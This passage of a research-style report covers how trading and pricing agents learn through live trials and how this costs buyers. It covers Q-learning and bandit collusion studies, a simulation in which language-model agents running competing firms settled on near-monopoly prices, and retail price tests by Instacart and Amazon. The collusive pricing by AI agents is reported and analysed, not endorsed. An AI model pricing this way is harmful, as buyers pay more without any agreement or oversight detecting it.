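His model shows why this can be profitable. In an example, trading costs 0.6 ticks per contract, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. A wave of buying or selling is coming half the time, and it moves the price by one tick only if replacement orders are scarce, which happens 30% of the time. Trading ahead of every wave would lose an average of 0.3 ticks per contract, but the trader can first buy one contract as a test, at an average cost of 0.6 ticks. In 15% of cases, the test shows that orders are scarce and a wave is coming,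 so the trader takes 50 contracts and makes 20 ticks. Averaged over all cases, that gain is 3 ticks, five times the cost of the test.

The records fit this account. Changes in the order book just after the eight traders' small orders helped explain how much those traders made on their next large orders. The same changes explained little or nothing about other traders' later profits, although everyone could see the order book. The information was effectively private, so other traders benefited little from the trial.

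The fast trader's small and large orders both trade against resting orders in the book. The people who placed those resting orders typically gain from the small order, because the fast trader pays them to trade at once. Counting only the effects of this trial order would therefore show a benefit to others. The harm comes from the large order, which buys from resting sellers just before the price rises or sells to resting buyers just before it falls. When the large order buys, the seller bears the loss if they would otherwise have cancelled in time. If the contract would instead have gone to someone in the coming wave of buyers, that buyer bears the loss by paying more. Trading records identify the seller, but they can't show what would have happened without the large order.

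*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) estimates that these traders made over $23 million in the same market in August 2010, mostly from a group it calls opportunistic traders, and partly from institutions, small investors and slower market makers. The estimates cover every strategy the high frequency traders used, so they don't show how much exploratory orders cost anyone. Rules on testing trading systems offer little protection against such orders, since a probing order can do exactly what its owner intended.

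A trader who already has a large position to buy or sell may not need special test orders. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) studies a trader who learns how far each order moves the price while making trades that were already needed. Ordinary trading supplies much of the data, as varying competition does for new ads. However, an early overestimate of the price effect can make the trader trade less, leaving too little data to correct the mistake. The paper's method guards against this by biasing its estimates downward and updating them only when the data give enough confidence.

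Automated bidders in advertising auctions can learn from ordinary bidding in the same way. But when several learn at once, they may settle on low bids and reduce the seller's revenue.

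## Pricing agents and what their experiments do to buyers and rivals

Pricing agents can all settle on high prices at buyers' expense, just as bidding agents can all settle on low bids. Buyers can also lose while the agents are still trying out prices, but those losses stop when the trials end, whereas a supracompetitive price can last for years.

Suppose the only two shops in a market each have 1,000 buyers a day at a competitive price of $10. For 90 days, each shop's agent charges a random 5% of buyers $11. If everyone still buys, the trials cost each shop's buyers $50 a day, or $4,500 in total. If both agents then settle at $10.20, each shop's buyers pay an extra $200 a day. Within 23 days, this exceeds the cost of the trials, and over the remaining 275 days of the year it adds up to $55,000.

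### Q-learning and its long trial phase

Most research on the lasting cost starts from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let simulated sellers compete using a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the prices that both firms charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the agent updates one cell:

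    new value = (1 − α) × old value
                + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor for future profit. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, an old value of $40, a profit of $3 and a best next value of $38 give a new value of $39.91. The agent explores by the epsilon-greedy rule to fill in the table.

Pairs of these agents typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but far more than the competitive price. If one agent cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they had no way to communicate. Prices were lower with three or four firms, but still well above the competitive level.

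Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though prices began to rise much earlier. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the total at about a million rounds and explains why. With 15 possible prices per firm, the table has 3,375 cells. Visiting each cell 20 times would take 67,500 rounds of random pricing, but an agent can't learn that price cuts bring retaliation while its rival is pricing at random, so the agents have to spend most rounds exploiting. At one round per hour, a million rounds take 114 years.

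How much the trials cost buyers depends heavily on which prices the agent may try. In Frick's version of the market, the range runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so eleven twelfths of it lies above the competitive price. Two firms that picked prices at random from this range would earn 40% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. An operator can therefore reduce the cost to buyers by narrowing the range, without changing the learning rule.

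### Three explanations for the same high price

Economists disagree about why simulated agents end up at high prices. The competing explanations are easiest to compare in a market where two firms each choose a high or a low price. A firm's profit per round is:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 3 | 0 |
| Firm charges the low price | 5 | 1 |

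This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more at the low price whatever its rival does, so in a single round both firms choose it and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both chose the high price.

Calvano and colleagues explain the high prices by learned punishment. A firm that cuts its price earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, but if its rival then charges the low price for two rounds, the firm earns only 1 in each, for a total of 7 over three rounds instead of 9. Agents can punish each other this way only if they can react to past prices. Calvano and colleagues also discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. Agents without memory, which couldn't punish, produced even less than those with memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the agents without memory had failed to find their best strategy.

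A different explanation is that the agents' trials coincide. Hansen, Misra and Pai found this in 2021 with UCB agents whose sales data contained little random noise. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) proves it for a wider set of learning rules. If two identical UCB agents choose between a high and a low price, both choose the same one in each round. Each earns 3 when both charge the high price and 1 when both charge the low one, so each estimates that the high price is more profitable. Neither ever charges less than its rival, so neither learns that doing so would earn it 5.

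The agents don't have to match in every round. Let h be the share of a firm's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and l the same share for the low price. Then

    average profit at the high price = 3h
    average profit at the low price  = 5(1 − l) + l = 5 − 4l
    the high price looks better if     3h + 4l > 5

If h and l are equal, they have to exceed five sevenths, or about 71%. If each agent picks its price by an independent coin toss, both shares are about 50%, and the low price looks twice as profitable as the high one. What the agents conclude therefore depends largely on how they randomise:

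| Rule that both agents use | Price they come to prefer |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy with a fixed share of random picks | Always the low price |
| Explore-then-commit with random trials | Sometimes the high price, but the chance falls exponentially as the trial phase gets longer |
| Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking share | Either, depending on the profits |
| Identical UCB | Always the high price |
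| UCB with different exploration settings | The high price in 41% of 73,000 simulated markets |

Explore-then-commit agents that try prices in a fixed rotation behave like identical UCB agents, so a fixed test schedule is riskier than a random one. When agents pick prices at random less and less often, exploring for longer doesn't reliably help. Early competition can even make matters worse, because an agent that has mostly charged the low price while its rival did the same will estimate that the low price earns little. A regulator therefore can't assume that low early prices will last.

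Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) report less worrying results in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. In their experiments, most bandit rules reached competitive prices. High prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB or Q-learning, and sellers with different rules quickly moved to competitive prices. The 41% in the table comes from agents that share a rule and differ only in one setting, so the two results are compatible. A market where most sellers rent the same pricing tool is closer to the case where high prices lasted.

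Too little exploration can also keep prices high. An agent may try the low price only when its rival is charging it too, earn 1, and never try it again. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) attributes this explanation to Abada and Lambin and to den Boer and colleagues. Bichler and colleagues cite a related study in which Q-learning agents that explored enough showed no collusion.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing in a simulation and running it again:

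| Suspected cause | Test | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | Force one agent to cut its price once, and see whether its rival's price falls and then recovers | Stop agents from reacting to rivals' price cuts |
| Trials that coincide | Compare the agents' trial dates, then rerun with independent random trials | Independent random trials, or different learning rules |
| Too little exploration | Rerun with more trials, or tell each agent what other prices would have earned | More exploration, or better estimates for untried prices |

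More trials solve the last problem but not necessarily the one before it, because agents that keep testing in step keep collecting the same misleading data. Estimating what untried prices would have earned may cost buyers the least, because it needs no extra live trials. Asker and colleagues found that agents colluded substantially less when given the basic fact that sales fall as prices rise.

### When firms choose how much their agents explore

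So far the exploration rate has been fixed, but in practice firms choose it, and exploring can hurt the firm that does it. Suppose one firm uses a greedy agent, which never explores and has settled on the low price. The other firm uses an epsilon-greedy agent that also prefers the low price but picks between the two prices at random in 10% of rounds, so it charges the high price in 5% of rounds.

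    explorer's average profit     = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
    greedy rival's average profit = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20

The trials cost the explorer 0.05 per round and earn its rival 0.20, but buyers who stay with the explorer during a trial pay more.

Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves that this holds for a class of pricing games with Q-learning agents that have no memory of past prices. Conjeaud also proves that when firms compete by choosing exploration rates, both earn more than the competitive profit whenever neither can gain by changing its rate. A firm that earned only the competitive profit against an exploring rival could always do better by switching to a greedy agent. If neither agent explores, both firms still earn more than the competitive profit on average, because some starting estimates lead both agents to the high price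 and keep them there.

In Conjeaud's simulations, firms also tend to settle on more exploration than would maximise their joint profit. An agent that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can take advantage of its rival until the rival learns this too. Each firm gains from learning faster than its rival, but together they spend less time at high prices, so buyers benefit from this "over-exploration". With more firms, profits fall closer to the competitive level. Conjeaud counts only long-run profits, however, so the results don't include what buyers pay during the trial phase.

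These results seem to contradict Douglas and colleagues, whose epsilon-greedy agents always learn to compete if they never stop exploring. One likely reason is that Douglas's agents average over their entire history, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent rounds. Conjeaud's agents can therefore alternate between periods of high and low prices.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from noisy sales data. Suppose two sellers each ignore the other's price in these estimates. If both explore less over time, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. If one varies its price much more than the other, it learns to respond well while the other usually keeps making mistakes, so each has a reason to explore more than its rival. If both explore at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive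 level, but both sellers pay what Wu and Zeevi call an "exploration tax".

The tax can be small compared with what buyers stand to lose from collusion. In one of their example markets, each seller's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, and costs are zero. The competitive price is $1.56 and the collusive price is $2.08. If each seller adds a random amount between −30 and +30 cents to its price each round, it loses 3 cents per round, or 1.2% of its revenue. Buyers gain about 1.5 cents per seller on average because they buy more when the price is low, though anyone who has to buy when the price is high loses. If both sellers settled at $2.08 instead, buyers would lose 73 cents per seller per round.

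Sellers who include rivals' prices in their demand estimates avoid the lasting tax and earn more than those who don't. If all sellers do this, prices converge to the competitive level.

### Faster learners and markets of language models

The long learning phase has been one of the main reasons to doubt that Q-learning results apply to real markets. Frick replaces Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a newer method that also updates its estimates for nearby prices after each round and explores more where it is less certain. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one round per hour, the agents earned on average about 30% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, which is less than they would have earned by pricing at random.

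In 36% of cases, an agent could not have gained by cutting its price for one round. Frick takes this as a sign that the high price was stable, and finds that agents in the successful runs had learned to punish price cuts. The percentage alone is weak evidence of learned punishment, because after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to gain from cutting them, it was 41%.

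Agents using another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, earned over 80% of the extra profit after about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices. They kept prices high without punishing anyone, and a rival could have undercut them. A regulator looking for punishment would have found none, even though buyers would have been worse off than with the agents that had learned to collude.

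Language models settle even faster. Lee had small, cheap models from four companies run four competing firms for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each mix of models. The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies. Most runs that settled did so within 30 rounds. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
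|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The GPT firms earned less than competitive firms would because their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. If all four firms charged $2.62, buyers would get only about a fifth of the benefit they would get at the monopoly price. An auditor who looked only at profits could mistake this market for a competitive one.

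Neither trial and error nor punishment explains the Claude and Gemini results well. In every run, all Claude firms opened at $2.50 and all Gemini firms at $3.00, so firms using the same model started at the same high price before they had tried any prices. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude firms lowered their prices only 18% of the time and Gemini firms only 22%.

Mixing models is not a reliable remedy. The market with one agent from each of the four models was nearly competitive, but Gemini and Claude together collected more than either did in a single-model market. With only 20 runs per market, no effect of mixing is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while most differences between the single-model markets are. All four models ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

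In mixed markets, Gemini kept prices highest but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose firms undercut it by a few cents and took its customers, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Lee points out that this matters for any law that assigns liability by conduct, because the firm that raises the price may not be the one that profits.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose only at adopting stations that had competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. When they all did, the increase was 30%, according to a webinar summary from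 MSI (2024), a marketing research institute.

This pattern is evidence against the idea that the software simply estimated demand better, since a station with no competitors should have gained from that too. Assad and colleagues also used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations, in case stations had adopted the software because their margins were about to change.

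Frick notes that margins rose gradually, over a couple of years. The delay suggests learning, though it may have been the managers adjusting the software who learned. Stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years is roughly 17,500 rounds. That is about a third of the number Frick's agents needed and less than a fiftieth of a million. Because of the delay, reviewers could have cleared the software after six months, before most of the harm appeared.

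### Why limiting exploration can keep prices high

Suppose two agents both charge the high price in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 3. A regulator limits exploration to protect buyers from erratic prices. Neither agent then tries the low price often enough to learn that it could earn 5, so both keep the high price. The limit spares buyers the cost of the trials but may leave them with the much larger cost of lasting high prices.

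The length of the trial phase matters in the same way. With the profits in that example, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues implies that every ten extra rounds of independent random trials cut the chance that both agents choose the high price by about 60%. A rule that shortened the trial phase from 50 rounds to 20 would make that outcome roughly 15 times as likely, though the chance would still be small.

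A regulator could instead limit only trials above the current price and leave price cuts unrestricted. When prices are already too high, trial cuts restart competition and benefit the buyers who are offered them. The cuts would have to be random and independent, because two agents that cut together would each earn 1 and return to the high price. The limit would also need an exception that lets agents try higher prices when their costs rise. None of the simulations described here tests such a one-sided limit.

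An auditor could also estimate a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by responding as well as possible to its rivals' actual prices. If both firms charge the high price, each could have earned 5 instead of 3, so regret is 2 per round and the auditor would flag it. But if the agents' trials always coincided, the seller's own records contain only profits of 3 and 1, and estimated regret is zero. Douglas and colleagues cite Hartline and colleagues (2025) for the point that even access to a seller's data and algorithm may not reveal whether it has learned to charge prices above the competitive level.

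The audit can also flag the wrong seller. In simulations by Wu and Zeevi, a seller that explored less than its rival kept accumulating regret even though prices stayed close to the competitive level. A useful audit would therefore need a threshold for regret per round. It would also need independent random trials to show what other prices would have earned, and someone would have to pay for them.

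Brown and MacKay propose banning pricing algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. This would make it impossible for agents to punish a rival's price cut, but the agents that Douglas and colleagues studied saw no rival prices and still ended up at the high price. A ban would also take away the data that let Wu and Zeevi's sellers reach competitive prices without constant trials. A ban is therefore most useful where tests have shown that agents punish price cuts.

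If many sellers use the same vendor's software, the vendor could make their trials independent, but it would have to randomize the trials themselves. Staggering the start dates isn't enough. When one of two identical UCB agents started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 simulated markets still ended at the high price. Breaking ties at random between equally good prices didn't prevent the high price either.

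Platforms can also change what sellers' agents learn. Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that pricing agents reached prices above competitive levels unless the platform intervened, for instance by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers. However, Conjeaud notes that in that study, some platform rules that work well with conventional sellers do harm when the sellers use Q-learning.

Coordination between agents can sometimes benefit buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates sellers whose agents choose both prices and advertising bids. If searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort, the agents learn to bid less for ads, which lowers sellers' costs and brings prices below the competitive level. Data from more than 2,000 Amazon search terms are consistent with this, but the evidence is only correlational. A platform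 that raised its minimum ad bid to recover the lost revenue would push the agents towards even lower bids. Raising its sales commission would recover some of the revenue and still leave buyers and sellers better off.

### What competition law covers

Lee noted in October 2026 that competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. When two agents learn separately from their own sales, there is little evidence of an agreement. American courts sometimes look for additional signs of coordination, such as regular communication or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Douglas and colleagues point out that their agents reach high prices without any of these signs.

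In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that competing Las Vegas hotels had not violated antitrust law by licensing the same pricing software. The court did not rule on whether the hotels had conspired with each other because, as Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* explains, the hotel guests who sued had dropped that claim before the appeal.

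Regulators have had more success where software draws on competitors' private data. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the settlement would let RealPage train its models on nonpublic data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and would bar it from giving subscribers rent data for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor would also oversee the company, according to Wiggin and Dana's *2025 antitrust round up*. The proposed settlement included no fine or finding of wrongdoing, and it needed a court's approval.

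Old data would make it harder for a landlord's agent to follow rivals' current prices, which should weaken its ability to punish price cuts. But the settlement would do nothing about agents that learn from their own results and happen to run their trials at the same time.

Some states have gone further. California made it easier to sue by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that rule out independent action, though they must still plausibly allege a conspiracy. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, even if that information is public. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes both changes. RealPage challenged the New York law on free speech and due process grounds, and its request to suspend enforcement was still pending in January 2026, according to Patterson Belknap's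 *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

The New York rule covers the exchange of secrets and also appears to stop a landlord's agent from using nearby advertised rents to estimate demand. If Wu and Zeevi's model applies to rents, agents that can't use advertised rents would have to vary their own rents more to learn what tenants will pay.

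## Price tests on real shoppers

Many American grocery shoppers have unknowingly helped retailers learn what people will pay. In 2022 the grocery delivery service Instacart bought Eversight, which makes price-testing software. According to CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation*, Instacart began offering pricing software to retailers in 2023. The software could show customers different prices for the same item in the same store at the same time, so the retailer could see how sales responded.

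Instacart said in late 2025 that ten retailers were running such tests. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) quotes the web page on which Instacart advertised the software. Instacart promised retailers 1% to 3% more sales and a 2% to 5% rise in the profit on each additional sale, and told them that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

### What 193 shoppers saw

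Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, investigated the tests in September 2025 with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a journalism nonprofit. They recruited 437 volunteers for five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room. In each session, the volunteers opened Instacart, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time and took screenshots. Nobody bought anything. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

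About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by less:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
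| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The researchers reported an average gap of about 7%, slightly more than the 6.3% calculated from these totals. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

Because everyone shopped at the same store at the same time, a sale or delivery can't explain the price gaps. The volunteers in the conference room also saw different prices, so location can't explain the gaps either. The volunteers were not typical Americans, so the study is better evidence that the price differences existed than of how many customers saw each price.

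Some tests changed only the apparent discount. Every volunteer at one Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A calculation based on prices paid would show no loss, even if the larger discount persuaded someone to buy ketchup they otherwise wouldn't have bought.

### The disputed $1,200

The researchers' most quoted estimate is that the tests could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the family's yearly grocery bill, which they put at $17,424 using Instacart's own estimate of $363 per person per month. Instacart calls the result "flat out wrong", objecting that the researchers chose a single, atypical basket and stretched the results of short tests over a year.

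The first objection is weak, since the study covered five stores and used two shopping lists. The second is much stronger, because the 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. The $1,200 is therefore how much more a family would pay if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest, not what an average family lost.

To work out the average loss, the researchers would have needed to know the price before each test. Take a box of Wheat Thins crackers at the Seattle Safeway. It cost $3.99 for 8% of the volunteers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%, which gives an average of $4.73. What the test did to shoppers depends on which of these was the old price:

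| Price before the test | Saw a higher price | Saw a lower price | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 92% | 0% | +$0.74 |
| $4.31 | 84% | 8% | +$0.42 |
| $4.69 | 62% | 16% | +$0.04 |
| $4.89 | 0% | 38% | −$0.16 |

Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. If that was true of these crackers, the last row applies and the test gave more than a third of shoppers a discount. Instacart also says that some customers saw slightly more than the old price and others slightly less, which fits the two middle rows better. The shares are rough because each online session had about 45 usable submissions, so 8% is only three or four people.

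*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, lists as a general finding that 92% of shoppers "paid more than lowest price". In the original report, that figure applies only to the Seattle store. At the North Canton Target, nearly 63% of volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

### Fair on average, expensive this week

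Instacart's main defence is that the tests were short and random and used no personal data. If test prices are evenly spread around the usual price, the higher and lower prices a household is randomly assigned balance out over time. How quickly this happens depends on how often the household is reassigned.

Suppose a family spends the $17,424 evenly over the year, or $335 a week, and a coin toss each week determines whether it pays 3.5% more than usual or 3.5% less. An expensive week costs it an extra $11.73. In any four-week month, about one family in 16 has four expensive weeks and pays $47 more. Over a year, gains and losses mostly cancel, and about two thirds of families pay within $85 of what they would have paid at the usual prices.

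If families are randomly assigned to one of two price groups for a whole year, half pay $610 extra and half save $610, which gives the researchers' figure of a $1,220 gap. A gap that large requires the tests to cover all of a family's groceries all year and never move the family to the other group. The researchers saw each volunteer's prices only once, so they couldn't tell how often people changed groups. Instacart described the tests as short-term, so a year in one group is unlikely.

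Price differences that even out over a year are also little help to a family that can't afford the expensive week. If the family goes without eggs because they cost $4.79 instead of $3.99, a cheap week in March doesn't make up for that.

How the software assigned prices also affected how much a single bill could change. Volunteers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, and at the Saint Paul Target seven groups covered nearly everyone. Suppose a basket contains 15 test items, each priced 30 cents above or below its usual price. The bill typically changes by about $1.16 if each item's price is drawn separately, because most of the differences cancel, but always by $4.50 if a single draw raises or lowers all the prices together. The real groups fell between these two cases, since one volunteer with the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

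The evidence on personal data mostly supports Instacart. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found no statistically significant differences. With 193 people they could have missed a small effect, and they didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway sessions. Gardner and Gedye point to patents that describe grouping customers by income or purchase history. Instacart answered that patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent is also poor evidence of what a company did. Instacart did say that food brands may use behavioural data to target discounts.

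Random assignment doesn't make people willing to take part, though. In a survey of 2,240 American adults, also from September 2025, 72% of recent Instacart users said they didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

Retailers gained information from the tests, but it's unclear how they used it. Instacart says such tests can show retailers where lower prices would raise sales. The advertised rise in profit per sale suggests that some retailers hoped to learn where they could charge more. Comparing prices from before and after the tests would show whether retailers raised or lowered them. As with ZipRecruiter's test, any lasting change could matter more than the test itself.

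Target had no business relationship with Instacart, which copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. Instacart ran the tests on Target's products to decide how large that charge should be. Shoppers who thought the prices were too high could easily have blamed Target, which had no part in setting them.

### How the tests ended

The researchers published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, had demanded information about Eversight. Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart’s controversial AI pricing tool*. On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform, writing that they "missed the mark for some customers".

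Instacart credits customer feedback for its decision to end the price tests, while Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits the exposure of the tests. Everything happened within two weeks, so it's hard to separate the effects of angry customers, politicians, investors and the FTC.

Retailers on Instacart may still charge different prices at different stores and learn from the differences. A high price then affects a whole neighbourhood instead of a random group of shoppers. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and brands may also keep testing promotions. If one shopper gets 10% off a $5 item and another gets 20% off, they pay $4.50 and $4.00, as they might have in a price test.

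The FTC has not announced any findings about the tests. In August 2026 it proposed a policy on undisclosed "personalized pricing", which it defines as using personal data to estimate what an individual will pay, according to Fortune (2026). A purely random test doesn't fit that definition. On 28 October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. James reports that this is a market study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to answer, so the first answers are due around mid-December 2026. DoorDash, another of the nine, plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

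Instacart also agreed in December 2025 to refund $60 million to customers in a settlement unrelated to price tests. The FTC had accused it of advertising free delivery and then charging fees, and of not telling people that a free trial would turn into a paid membership.

### Amazon's DVD prices in 2000

Amazon had run into similar trouble 25 years earlier, when it gave customers random discounts on DVDs. People compared prices on the online forum DVD Talk, and some suspected that Amazon was charging its regular customers more. David Streitfeld reported in the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that one customer saw the price of the film *Titus* fall from $26.24 to $22.74 after he deleted the files that identified him to Amazon.

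A random test can produce this result, even though it looks like a penalty for loyalty. If the software uses such a file to keep track of each visitor's price, deleting the file makes the visitor look new and triggers another random draw. The new price may be lower or higher, but people who get a lower one may be more likely to tell others about it.

Amazon said the prices were random and did not depend on who the customer was. It refunded 6,896 buyers an average of $3.10 each, about $21,400 in total. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the test a mistake, and Amazon promised to charge every buyer the lowest test price in any future test.

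That promise makes the lowest price the baseline, whatever customers paid before the test. Under the same rule, 92% of the Seattle volunteers would have been due a refund, averaging 80 cents a box, if they had bought the crackers. People who saw a high price and decided not to buy would get no refund.

### Project Nessie

The third case is an allegation that Amazon disputes. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 over its alleged monopoly power, and part of the case concerns a pricing algorithm known internally as Project Nessie. Entrepreneur reports that, according to the FTC, Amazon began testing it in 2010 to find out whether other online shops were tracking its prices. In parts of the complaint quoted by GeekWire, the FTC alleges that the algorithm picked products whose price rises Amazon expected rivals to match, raised the price and kept it there if they did. If they didn't,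 it restored the old price, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon project nessie algorithm ftc antitrust case* (2023).

Amazon wanted to know how competitors would respond, whereas the firms in the other two cases wanted to know how shoppers would. A successful trial cost buyers more than a failed one. Suppose Amazon and a rival each sell 500 units of an item a day at $20, and Amazon raises its price to $22. If the rival stays at $20 and Amazon goes back after a day, Amazon's customers lose at most $1,000. If the rival follows and everyone still buys, customers of the two shops lose $2,000 a day for as long as the higher price lasts, and half of that loss falls on people who never visited Amazon.

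The FTC puts Amazon's excess profit from Nessie at more than $1 billion. That figure doesn't include what rivals' customers may have overpaid.

Amazon says this account "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. According to Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, an Amazon spokesman said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and was scrapped. The Verge Today says Amazon reportedly stopped using it in 2019, and the FTC alleges that Amazon has repeatedly considered turning it back on.

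Former employees give Amazon's explanation some support. According to GeekWire, they said that after Target ended a sale, Amazon and other shops could stay stuck at the sale price because they were all still matching each other. The same mechanism could undo a sale, by trying $20 again for an item that had been cut from $20 to $15, or push a price to a new high, by trying $22 for an item that already cost $20. Amazon's records of prices before each increase would be some of the best evidence of which happened more often.

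No court has decided whether Nessie was illegal. A federal judge let the FTC's case go ahead in 2024, and in March 2025 the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims about the project, Law360 reports. The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). In October 2026, Amazon and the FTC were arguing over whether to keep that date (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Amazon asked the judge on 16 October to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*.

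### Which tests outsiders can find

| | Amazon DVDs | Project Nessie, as alleged | Instacart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced the trial | Random DVD customers | Buyers of selected products, and rival shops | Random grocery shoppers |
| Did they know? | No | No | No |
| Who gained | Amazon, and buyers with larger discounts | Amazon, and probably rivals that followed | Retailers and Instacart, and shoppers shown lower prices |
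| How it came to light | Customers compared prices | A government lawsuit | Volunteers compared carts |
| What stopped it | Complaints and press coverage | Amazon's own decision | Publicity and political pressure |

Shoppers could expose the DVD and Instacart tests by comparing prices because different people saw different prices at the same time. But Nessie, as the FTC describes it, changed a product's price over time, so two customers comparing prices at the same moment would have seen no difference. An outsider would have needed a history of prices at Amazon and its rivals, and even that would have shown only which company changed its price first, without explaining why.

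Nessie is also the closest of the three to an autonomous pricing agent. People at Amazon switched it on and off, but as the FTC describes it, the algorithm chose the products, raised the prices and decided whether to keep the increases. No case of a present-day AI agent running its own price trials on shoppers appears to have become public between mid-2026 and early December. Such an agent could vary prices by customer, by store or over time, but shoppers who compare carts would detect only the variation by customer. In its October orders, the FTC asked companies for the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices, and the answers could reveal more.

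## Learning with fewer live trials

The simplest way to spare other people the cost of trials is to run fewer of them. An operator should first check whether the agent needs to explore, since ordinary business may already vary enough for the agent to learn from. If ordinary business doesn't vary enough, the agent may be able to calculate what other actions would have earned, learn from very small changes, or practise on past records and in simulated markets.

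### Relying on natural variety

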